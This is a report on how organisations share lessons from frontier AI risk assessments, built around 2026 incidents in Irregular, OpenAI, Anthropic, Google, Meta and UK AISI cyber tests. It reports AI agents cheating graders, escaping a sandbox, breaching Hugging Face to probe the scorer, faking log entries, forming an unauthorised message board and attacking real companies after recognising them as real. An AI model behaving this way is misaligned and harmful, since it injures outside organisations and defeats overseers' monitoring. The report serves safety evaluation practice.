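# Sharing lessons from frontier AI risk assessments between organisations

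## Who assesses frontier AI risk and what there is to share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases such a model, and often afterwards, people test it for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. They also test how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. These tests are part of a risk assessment, the whole process of judging what harm a model could cause. The practice is only a few years old, and assessors make mistakes. Whether organisations can avoid repeating each other's mistakes depends on who does the assessing and what there is to share.

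### The assessors

Developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are the companies that train frontier models. They test their own models, decide whether to release them, and usually publish some of the findings in a model report, or "system card". They have the most access to the models and the most obvious interest in a good result.

Government AI institutes test advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has been building a testing team since November 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within the standards agency NIST. State bodies can use national security knowledge in their tests, which UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists as an advantage. UK AISI also wrote there that the science was too young for any outside test to certify a model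 as safe.

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that build or run tests of a developer's models, and their roles vary considerably. Irregular, a security company, supplied test environments in which Anthropic's models attempted hacking exercises, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. METR, a research organisation, writes its own reports. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), four developers gave METR nonpublic information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. Even so, the report leaves out some supporting context and does not publicly mark each omission.

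*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessment is voluntary, that access and rigour vary widely, and that a few developers account for most participation. Companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders repeat the assessment. Each assessor therefore has different information, and an evaluator who works with several developers may be the only one able to notice a fault they share.

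### One assessment, from threat model to decision

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a new AI model could help an unskilled criminal attack critical infrastructure. The assessor starts with a threat model, which describes how the AI model's abilities could lead to that harm, including who the attacker is, which steps they cannot manage today, and what the AI model would add. The assessor then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger some protective action, ideally before anyone has seen the test results.

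Already at this point the scope can be wrong. UK AISI found that performance varied greatly between different areas of cyber work, so a model that fails in one may still be useful to an attacker in another. A narrow test would clear it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. (In the risk-management standards they draw on, "risk evaluation" means judging whether a risk is acceptable. In AI testing an evaluation is simply a structured test, and that is the sense that matters here.)

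The assessor then builds the tests. UK AISI uses automated question sets, long tasks for agents (models that use software tools over many steps), probing by human experts, and studies that compare people working with and without the model. Assessors usually test hacking ability with a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a target system and find a hidden secret string, the flag. The computers, the network and the fictional scenario make up the test environment.

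Environments go wrong in several ways. Some give the answer away. CAISI found that agents had discovered a flag accidentally left in a configuration file they could access. Others add obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that errors in using tools accounted for more than half of failed tasks. An environment may also be less closed than its operators believe. Anthropic's prompts told its models that they had no internet access when they did.

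The assessor then tries to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. This can mean trying different prompts, adding tools, retraining the model on similar tasks or switching off its safeguards. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. The computing budget also affects the result. Hacking agents keep improving as evaluators let them produce ten or a hundred times more text, so the score from a test that stops early partly reflects where it stopped. In 2024 UK AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker would.

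Each run of the test produces a transcript, which records what the model wrote and did. A grader, often an automatic one, turns the outcome into a score. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an assessor cannot tell from the score alone whether the measurement worked. One of their examples is a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, which led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores can also be too high because models cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that every model the institute had checked tried to cheat on some of its cyber tests. The institute's staff read transcripts by hand before they publish a capability result.

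Finally, someone compares the scores with the threshold and with a baseline, such as the performance of human experts, and the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or test further. Even correct scores can mislead readers at this stage. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress, but OpenAI had used a format with a single correct choice. When SecureBio, which created the test, ran both models in its harder format, where the model must pick out all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format may have become too easy to distinguish between the two models. OpenAI was not careless in using it, because SecureBio published its recommendation to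 use the harder format only after OpenAI's report.

Deadlines let early errors affect the rest of an assessment. UK AISI described a tiered plan in 2024 in which quick automated tests come first, and only a surprising or worrying result triggers slower, more thorough tests, which can take several weeks. If a quick test wrongly finds nothing, the slower test that might have caught the mistake never runs. UK AISI called this an open question.

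### What an assessor could pass on

A finished assessment produces four kinds of knowledge. The most familiar is results, such as a model's score and whether it fell below a threshold. Results matter to anyone deciding what to do about that model, but they lose much of their value when the next model arrives.

Developers publish far less about their methods, which are the tasks, prompts, tools and grading rules that produced the results. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 and compared them with a reporting checklist. None gave the full elicitation procedure or a sample question from the tests it used, and none stated concretely what finding would prove its conclusions wrong. Three reports are a small sample, and there are good reasons to withhold some details. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*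 warns that published test questions can leak into later models' training data and spoil the test. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* gives a similar reason for keeping the institute's methodology confidential. Guidance on general technique is easier to share. For instance, UK AISI and CAISI staff worked together on *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to examining transcripts.

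Failures of method are cases in which a test measured something other than its designers intended, or ran outside the limits they had set. The benchmark CVE-Bench shows why these are more useful to other organisations than almost anything else an assessor has. It asks an agent to exploit a known software vulnerability, and the grader checks for an effect on the target server, for example that it has stopped responding. When CAISI searched its old transcripts, it found that models had passed by overloading the server without using the vulnerability. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, late 2025) reports such false successes in at least 4.8% of the runs on CAISI's internal version of the benchmark, compared with 0.3% or less for each type of cheating it reports on two other benchmarks.

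The CVE-Bench loophole matters to everyone who runs the benchmark, on any current or future model, whereas a score describes only one model. CAISI saw several models from different developers exploit the same gaps. The same kind of fault, a grader that checks for an effect without checking its cause, can occur in tests that share no code with CVE-Bench. The repair was also reusable, since the benchmark's developers had released and explained a version that closed several loopholes, and CAISI said it would adopt the changes.

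Failures of method are probably also what assessors publish least. Nobody seems to have counted them, so the evidence is indirect. It is hard to explain what went wrong with a method to readers who have never seen it described, and the reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave the least detail about methods. An organisation that admits to a faulty test also casts doubt on scores it has already released, often over a fault that no outsider would have noticed. Assessors have published more of these failures since late 2025, but the sources that Kirgis and colleagues name for their catalogue of such faults are all institutes, evaluators or academics. Anthropic published its account of a faulty environment after its models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

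That was an incident, the remaining kind of knowledge: an event in which a model or a test caused harm or crossed a boundary its operator had set. UK AISI had one of its own in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, according to UK AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. UK AISI had described something close to one a few days earlier. A cyber task that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve drove a model to run code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. (One could argue that the model had crossed a boundary as soon as it used the outside service. The line between the two terms depends on where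 the operator drew its limits.)

In a number of the July runs, too, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. UK AISI cautions that this does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, since some misbehaved even with proper instructions. Still, other evaluators can use this detail, and it first appeared in an event that harmed nobody.

### When a lesson is actionable

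Here, a lesson is a statement of what went wrong or right in an assessment, under which conditions, and what another organisation should check or change. It is actionable if the recipient can tell whether it applies to them and what to check. "Secure your test environments" is too general to meet either criterion. The CVE-Bench lesson meets both, since it applies to organisations whose grader checks only the state of the target. They should read the transcripts of successful runs to see whether the model used the intended vulnerability.

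Official documents use the word "actionable" slightly differently. The *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, calls an assessment actionable when it can directly inform measures against the risk. A lesson must also make sense to people who did not run the assessment and may work with other models and tools.

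Some lessons transfer between organisations better than others. An evaluator can check whether its own machines can reach the internet, whatever model it tests. Lessons about elicitation are harder to transfer, and UK AISI has called current methods "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks". A tip about prompting may be true but useless to other organisations if it omits the model, the tools and the computing budget.

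### Sharing, reporting and responding

Developers have promised to exchange this kind of knowledge since July 2023, when seven of them made voluntary commitments at the White House. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) commits them to work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing so. It covers faulty tests only by implication, under best practices for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Four of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*).

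The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. The Forum's members have since signed their own sharing agreement.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
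| Direction | Several directions | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security across the field | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Information sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust. Incident reporting is usually required by a law, regulation or order, and the duty applies only to events that meet defined criteria. In UK AISI's July incident, the institute carried out incident response when it stopped every run within an hour of the alert and later worked with GitHub, the software platform involved, to remove what the agents had left behind. It shared information by publishing lessons for other evaluators. A formal notice to a regulator would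 have been incident reporting.

The Forum leaves near misses and other minor warning signs mainly to voluntary sharing, and it warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. It also warns against sending recipients too much material that isn't clearly relevant to their decisions. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply with any reporting duty, so one would expect it to favour narrow duties. But its point that some problems fall below reporting thresholds still holds for failures of method. The faulty CVE-Bench grader harmed nobody, so a rule covering only harmful events would never have brought it to light.

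## One test-environment mistake at four companies in 2026

Unlike the faulty CVE-Bench grader, a mistake in tests that the security company Irregular supplied to several developers did damage outside the laboratory. Irregular's hacking exercises ran on machines with a live internet connection, while the instructions to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models stated that there was none. Models from these two developers and from Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations, and apparently nobody at the four companies or at Irregular noticed before late July 2026. Whether the same fault at four competitors is an argument for sharing lessons depends largely on the dates.

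### The breach at Hugging Face

The discovery began with a separate incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 16 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its infrastructure. It did not yet know which model had powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been running an internal test of hacking ability, with the models' usual refusals reduced, in an environment without direct internet access. The models could only install software through an internal proxy server. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, escaped the environment, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

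OpenAI's August technical report dates the escape to July 8 and the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and made the connection a day later. The report also lists warnings from before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents using internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On June 27, a monitoring alert led staff to the same hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the proxy. They took it offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on July 7, one day before the escape. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In this case, people within the company noticed warning signs in time, but the information did not reach colleagues who could have acted on it.

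ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against confusing this breach with the ones in Irregular's tests. Irregular had no part in it, and OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier, whereas Irregular's environments were already open to the internet. To avoid Irregular's problem, an evaluator has to check whether its test machines can reach the internet. Avoiding OpenAI's is much more work, because the evaluator has to look for unknown flaws in the software that seals its tests.

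### Anthropic's review

On Thursday, July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic started searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cyber tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found the first suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had identified six runs, across three exercises, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. On Monday, July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. By the time it published its account on July 30, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

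Four of the six runs hit the same company, where Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third exercise, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

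The July review was quick but incomplete. On September 9 Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in a January run by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, which has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This brings the total to seven runs, the earliest of which was about six months old when the July review began.

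### How the tests went wrong

Anthropic attributes the mismatch between its prompts and Irregular's machines to a misunderstanding between the two companies, though neither company's account explains who misunderstood what. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post from August, Irregular calls the internet access unintentional but argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it is less realistic. One plausible reading is that Irregular considered a connection a normal part of a realistic exercise, while Anthropic thought the exercise had no internet access. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers.

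One of Irregular's exercises tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at the production database of a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that such a name does not belong to a real business, but they missed that this one matched a little-known domain. The model's instructions gave the target's name and the internal addresses of the simulated version. The models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they targeted the real domain.

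The open connection mattered more than the matching name. In a sealed environment, the match would have been harmless because no model could have reached the domain's real owner. Only one of Anthropic's incidents involved a fictional company whose name matched a real one, and in the others the models got into real systems without such a match.

In three of the four incidents Anthropic described, the model had trouble reaching its intended target before it went looking elsewhere, a pattern that has received less attention. The oddest case was in January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that Claude accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but could not because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software. Claude tried to give up seven more times during the run. In some runs of UK AISI's July incident,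 the agent also had reason to think that no permitted solution existed. Checking the network is therefore only part of what evaluators can learn from these incidents.

Anthropic's explanation of the models' behaviour has changed as well. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (roughly, of the model's own conduct), arguing that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims. Claude's reasoning had leaned towards the simulation despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic reran parts of Mythos 5's transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. That seems right, but it explains only how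 the models reached real systems, not why they kept attacking when the signs pointed to real targets. Proper isolation would have hidden that second problem.

### Three more companies

Irregular also ran tests for other developers, and in late July it told them about the fault. OpenAI heard on July 29 and published an account on August 4 (OpenAI, 2026). In its case, the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. The model appeared to exploit a basic weakness in the real site, and it used credentials it found there.

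Meta disclosed its case in the same week. It confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had gained internet access through the evaluator's misconfiguration and exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The Information, a news site, also reported that the model had altered that company's internal environment, but ComplexDiscovery points out that Meta has not confirmed this.

Google said nothing publicly until September 18, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). In one run, Gemini guessed a password and entered the service of a real company that had the same name as the fictional one in the test. In two others, it searched for the name online, found login details for other companies in public repositories, and used them.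 Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* gives Google's reasons for its silence: Gemini had stopped each time it identified the service as real, and the companies had not been harmed. Google also considered that its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That may be a fair view of the model, although it had already entered three companies' systems by the time it stopped. But the test environment failed, because it let Gemini reach real services.

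| Developer | Date of the runs | How the developer learned | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own reviews, in July and August | July 30 and September 9 |
| OpenAI | No date in its disclosure | From Irregular, July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | No public date | From Irregular, late July | First week of August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | September 18 |

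### One issue or several

The companies disagree about how many incidents there were. Irregular wrote in August that every disclosure after July 30 concerned "the same underlying issue" and that the incidents were not materially separate. It traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular said the same of Google's case when Google came forward. Anthropic described three incidents in July, each in a different fictional scenario, and the January run was another exercise.

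The two companies' counts conflict, probably because they mean different things by a scenario. Irregular's post concentrates on the exercise with the unlucky name, which several of its customers ran, while Anthropic counts every exercise in which Claude got out. Irregular mentions "issues" in the plural and attributes most of them to internet access controls, but leaves out the malicious package and the scan of 9,000 targets. Each company also benefits from its own way of counting, since Irregular, as the supplier, looks better with one bad scenario than with four, and Anthropic, as the developer, looks better if the fault lies with a supplier.

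Victims are even harder to count. Irregular writes that different models attacked the domain with the matching name, so the company in Anthropic's most serious incident, the site in OpenAI's report and the first of Google's three companies may be the same. None of the developers has named it, so an outsider adding up the published figures could count it three times.

Constantin argues that four laboratories losing control of four models would be evidence about the models' abilities, whereas one misconfigured environment is evidence about how suppliers are managed. This is right about the cause, since a single fault at one supplier put four developers' models on the internet, and one repair could take them all off it. But the argument goes too far in treating the models' aggression as simply what the exercise required. Anthropic's September analysis found recklessness in its own models under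 the same conditions, and not all the models behaved that way. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the research model and, by Google's account, Gemini stopped when they reached the same conclusion. Knowing that there was one cause is useful for repairing test environments, but it is little guide to how much harm the fault did or how the models behaved.

### Would a warning have prevented the repeats?

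Even if the four developers had agreed to tell each other about every incident on the day they found it, they would have had nothing to report about this fault before July 23, because nobody had found it. Every run with a known date took place before then. OpenAI and Meta have not dated theirs, though Constantin's article places the incidents in May, which cannot be true of all of them given Anthropic's dates. Irregular says it had resolved the issue before Anthropic published on July 30, but CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company gives few details of the repair. So a warning about the incident could not have stopped these breaches. Calling them "repeats" is also slightly misleading, because several customers used the same faulty supplier before anyone looked closely at the output.

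Comparing assumptions about the set-up is more promising, but a company would do better to compare them with its supplier than with a competitor. If Anthropic and OpenAI had exchanged notes in the spring, each would have learned that the other's models had also been told there was no internet access, and they would have agreed on a false assumption. Only someone who looked at Irregular's machines could have corrected them. A client and its supplier might have spotted the mismatch by going through one written specification together. Trying to reach the internet from inside the test machine before the first run would almost certainly have exposed it. Neither step requires competitors to share anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had no adequate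 process for verifying that environments meant to be sealed actually were.

Reading the transcripts earlier might also have revealed the problem. Anthropic found its first evidence on the day it began to look, in records that went back to April, but by then it knew what to look for. Previously it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, and the problem runs numbered six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample containing a fraction *p* of the transcripts has a 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ chance of including at least one of the six, which is about 6% for a 1% sample and about 47% for a 10% sample.

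The reviewer would then have to recognise the problem in a transcript of an exercise where the model is supposed to attack things. Irregular says that the breaches usually came late, after hundreds of steps, and that existing monitoring tools also flag most of the legitimate activity. Occasional sampling would probably have missed the breaches. Searching every transcript for signs of internet access would have been much more likely to find them, but Anthropic's July search did not cover every transcript.

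The January run is the best argument for sharing. Claude found the same way out that the research model later used, so at least part of the fault had been there for months. If Anthropic had read that transcript in January and told Irregular, Irregular could have closed the connection before the April and May runs. There would have been plenty of time, since in July only six days passed between Anthropic's first suspicion and Irregular's warning to OpenAI. This assumes that the January opening and the ones in the other developers' tests were the same fault. Irregular's mention of one underlying issue suggests that they were but doesn't prove it. Sharing also depends on someone reading the transcript first, and the lesson would have had to go to the supplier, because a developer does not know who else uses the same environment.

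Even an evaluation supplier may not know which runs a fault affected. SC Media's October commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether a supplier that discovers a bad configuration three months later could tell each client whether that client's runs had used it. The article proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", much as software teams record which version ran and with what settings. Without such records, a supplier can warn all its clients but can't tell them whose results are in doubt.

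In one case that summer, a faulty test went ahead after a public warning. On July 25, four days after OpenAI announced its models' escape, UK AISI started the test that led to its own incident. UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so news of a flaw in a sealed environment did not obviously apply to its test. According to OpenAI, the test's prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what they could and could not do with the open internet. Anthropic had by then found breaches in exercises whose prompts set no limits on where to search, a problem closer to UK AISI's, but it did not publish its findings until July 30.

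UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response to its own incident. One case over four days is weak evidence, and perhaps no organisation could have changed its plans that quickly. Still, the recipients of OpenAI's warning would have had to look beyond the particular flaw and ask what their agents could do with whatever access they had.

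### What the disclosures set off

The disclosures prompted other organisations to look for similar problems. Anthropic says that OpenAI's announcement prompted its review. Irregular took steps to contain the problem after working on it with a customer, evidently Anthropic, and warned the other developers within days. As a result of its own July 21 announcement, OpenAI thus learned on July 29 of another breach by its models. (According to the headline of Constantin's article, Irregular informed all four developers, but Anthropic says it informed Irregular.) There is no particular reason to think anyone would have searched those transcripts that summer without the disclosures.

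Sharing also helped the owners of the affected systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had known about the intrusion, so they would have had no reason to secure their systems against it. Anthropic also found the January transcripts while preparing to share with METR, which exposed the gap in its own review. It had just finished a search that it thought was complete, so it would have had less reason to gather the transcripts again for itself.

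Some disclosures came after press reports rather than as part of this chain. Google had known about its breaches since late July but confirmed them only after a newspaper had the story. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. Some of those disclosures probably followed from others and some from journalists' questions, so the total doesn't measure what voluntary sharing achieved.

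Google's silence probably did not cause another breach, because Irregular had fixed the fault and Anthropic had already published the cause. Irregular wrote in August that it had timed its post to follow comments from "all relevant customers", a group that evidently did not include Google. But the delay kept some evidence about the models from other developers for seven weeks. Anthropic had cautioned in July that three incidents with three different models were too few to show whether newer models respond better when they discover that a target is real. Google had three more runs from the same supplier's tests, and by its own account the model stopped every time.

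## Finding a lesson and writing it so that others can act on it

Evidence of Anthropic's earliest breach sat in its transcripts for months. To turn such an event into a lesson, an organisation has to find it, preserve the evidence, establish the causes, separate what is specific to its set-up from what others share, write the lesson down and have an outsider check it. An error at one step affects the rest. For instance, if a search misses most of the relevant runs, even careful investigators can settle on the wrong cause.

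### Searching transcripts and network logs

In the transcript of a hacking test, an attack on a real company can look like part of the exercise. A network log records which outside machines the test machine contacted, regardless of what the model was told about internet access. If the test environment is meant to be closed, any connection to an outside address is a reason to investigate.

UK AISI discovered its July incident through general security monitoring. According to its *Incident Report*, security staff received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Staff later searched all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert readers, and catalogued 19 unauthorised actions over about three days. The use of Tor triggered the alert, so an agent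 with an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

A keyword search of transcripts is quick, but it finds only what the searcher thought to look for. METR had this problem when it investigated the breach at Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. METR noted that the material was incomplete. OpenAI then searched for traces of a message board that the agents had set up without permission and found 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. METR substantially revised its report as it received more data.

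METR's own automated search for records that agents had tampered with also missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Investigators can reduce the risk of missing cases by first testing a search on ones they already know about.

### Why one organisation may never see a rare failure

Anthropic's July review found failures in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If each run independently has that chance, *p*, of failing, an organisation that reads *n* runs has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure.

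| Runs read | Chance of finding at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 4% |
| 10,000 | about 35% |
| 70,000 | about 95% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the reader recognises every failure. Even so, an evaluator with 1,000 runs could read them all and still have a 96% chance of finding nothing. If ten organisations each read 10,000 runs with the same failure rate, each would probably find nothing, but there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them found a failure. The others would benefit only if an organisation that found one told them about it.

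The six runs were not independent. Four came from the exercise with the unlucky company name, and the other two came from two different exercises. Anthropic therefore had at most three independent incidents, and perhaps fewer, since all three depended on open internet connections at the same supplier. If incidents occur at a rate of three per 141,006 runs, an organisation needs about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, twice the earlier figure. The rate is also very uncertain, because three incidents are statistically compatible with a long-run average of anything from about 0.6 to 8.8 in a batch of that size.

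Finding one failure is also much easier than finding them all. Someone who read 70,000 of Anthropic's runs at random would very probably have found at least one of the six. But they would have had only a 50% chance of finding the malicious package, which appeared in a single run, and less than a 25% chance of finding all three incidents.

Because the breaches are clustered, they are easier to find if the reader knows which exercise to check. If the exercise with the matching name had run 1,000 times, reading 100 of those transcripts would have given a 34% chance of finding a breach, about the same as reading 10,000 from the whole collection. Evaluators should therefore sample from each exercise separately, and a warning that identifies the type of exercise can save its recipients most of the reading.

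### Preserving the evidence

Containing an incident can make it harder to investigate. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR could not run the model to test its explanations. Anthropic was able to run such tests with Mythos 5.

The records of the attack also had gaps. Some test machines reset during a run and lost part of the transcript. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the timing. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but cannot rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. The fakes METR saw were small and obvious experiments,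 but they are a good reason to keep at least one log that the agent cannot write to.

An investigator also needs to know the circumstances of the run. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that structured information, such as the user's prompts, helps to explain why an agent caused harm, and that existing reporting processes are not sufficient for this. In Irregular's tests, an investigator with only the prompt or only the machine's settings would have missed the mismatch between them. Two companies held the evidence. Irregular recommends that organisations agree, before an incident happens, on a framework for sharing transcripts.

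### From a cause to a general lesson

OpenAI first said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. (It did no such check.)

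METR's finding changes the lesson. If the agents were looking for the answers, other evaluators should make sure that agents can't access them. If the agents were trying to fool the scorer, that would do little to stop them, and evaluators would also have to ask why the agents were doing it. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the intended vulnerability can't be exploited in roughly 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs.

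The general lesson is probably that a persistent agent with an impossible task will look for any way out that its environment allows. The problem doesn't seem limited to this benchmark, since agents also faced blocked or seemingly impossible tasks in several of the incidents at UK AISI and Irregular. These cases are a biased sample, because they came to light when something went wrong and would not include agents that simply gave up.

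Writers can separate local details from general ones by asking which could change without preventing the failure. OpenAI's agents communicated through a software repository that they all used to install packages. The particular product is a local detail, because supposedly isolated agents might communicate through any service they can all write to. A lesson should also state which models it was based on, since it may not hold for later ones. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

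Causes in the model's training are harder to establish. In July, according to The Decoder, METR proposed that developers systematically log misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases to find the underlying "motives" and how training produced them. METR's work on Hugging Face did not cover the model's training.

### A model record

The record below is an illustration written for this report, not a form that any organisation uses. It covers the exercise in which a fictional target's name matched a real domain.

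| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conditions | An outside supplier built the hacking exercise. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but the test machine had it. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain. |
| What happened | In four of Anthropic's runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It took credentials and reached a production database. OpenAI reported a similar run. |
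| Cause | Developer and supplier misunderstood each other about internet access, and the supplier's name check missed a little-known domain. |
| Warning sign | The model cannot reach its assigned target and then contacts an address outside the test network. |
| Check to run | Before each batch, try to reach the internet from the test machine and look up every invented name. Afterwards, search the network logs for outside addresses. |
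| Fix | Block outside connections unless the test needs them. State in the prompt which systems are off limits. Replace any name that matches a real one. |
| Confidence | High for the open connection and the matching name, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular all report. Lower for the effect of a clearer prompt, which Anthropic only calls likely. |
| Unknown | How many runs reached the real domain across all of Irregular's customers, and whether the domain existed when Irregular chose the name. |

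The conditions come first so that recipients can stop reading if their tests are different. Listing both causes matters because an evaluator who only replaced the name would leave the connection open. The record leaves out how the model broke in, because nobody needs that detail to check their own machines.

The confidence entry needs some care because OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, gives the same two conditions as Anthropic's, but OpenAI learned of the problem from Irregular.

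The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has an entry on the same event. Readers can learn from its summary which model broke in, what it took and that it continued after recognising that the target was probably real. That is enough for counting incidents, but the summary omits the unintended internet connection, which readers would need to know about to prevent another one.

### OpenAI's disclosure process

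OpenAI used to publish, at irregular intervals, cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It often waited until it had several cases or added them to a new model's system card, according to a company post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. This changed after Reuters revealed the takeover of the German-language wiki in September. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the takeover. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully address the claim about executives.

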